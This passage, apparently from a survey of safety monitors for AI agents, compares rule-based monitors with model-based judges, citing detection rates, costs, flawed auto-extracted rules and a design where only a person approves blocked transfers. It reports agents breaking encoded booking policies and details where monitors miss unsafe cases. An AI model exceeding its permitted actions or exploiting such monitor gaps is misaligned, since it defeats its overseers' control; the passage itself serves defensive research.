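| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Claude's gain amounts to only three of the 50 tasks. The comparison also doesn't test temporal monitors, which can use the customer's earlier confirmation if the software records it as an event. But something still has to recognise that "go ahead, that's fine" is a confirmation. Formal monitors do badly when the harm lies in the text itself. On a benchmark with many cases of privacy leaks and bad advice, the rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records, and also flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

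Formal monitors need far less computation than model-based judges. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built their own version of the PolicyGuard judge, which made 347 model calls in 250 airline conversations and lengthened them by 74%. Their rule-based gate took microseconds per decision and made no model calls. It reduced the share of booking changes that broke the encoded rules from 66.3% to 2.6%.

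Writing the rules takes more work. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract them from the written policy, and automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline. One candidate required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the tools for identifying customers.

A formal monitor always returns the same verdict for the same trace, whereas a judge's verdict can change with the wording of a message or an update to the model. Engineers can therefore reproduce a formal monitor's mistakes and correct them. But *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and a wrong rule fails every time it applies. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also points out that blocking forbidden calls does not ensure that the agent completes its task. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, blocking a call with a warning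 improved compliance for five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four of them, because the agent had no chance to recover.

The two methods can work together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, recommends that a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, and never the reverse. For the customer-file rule, the monitor would block every unapproved transfer of a labelled file, and the judge would read unlabelled files and send doubtful cases to a person. The judge could also stop a transfer the monitor had allowed, but only a person could approve one the monitor had blocked.
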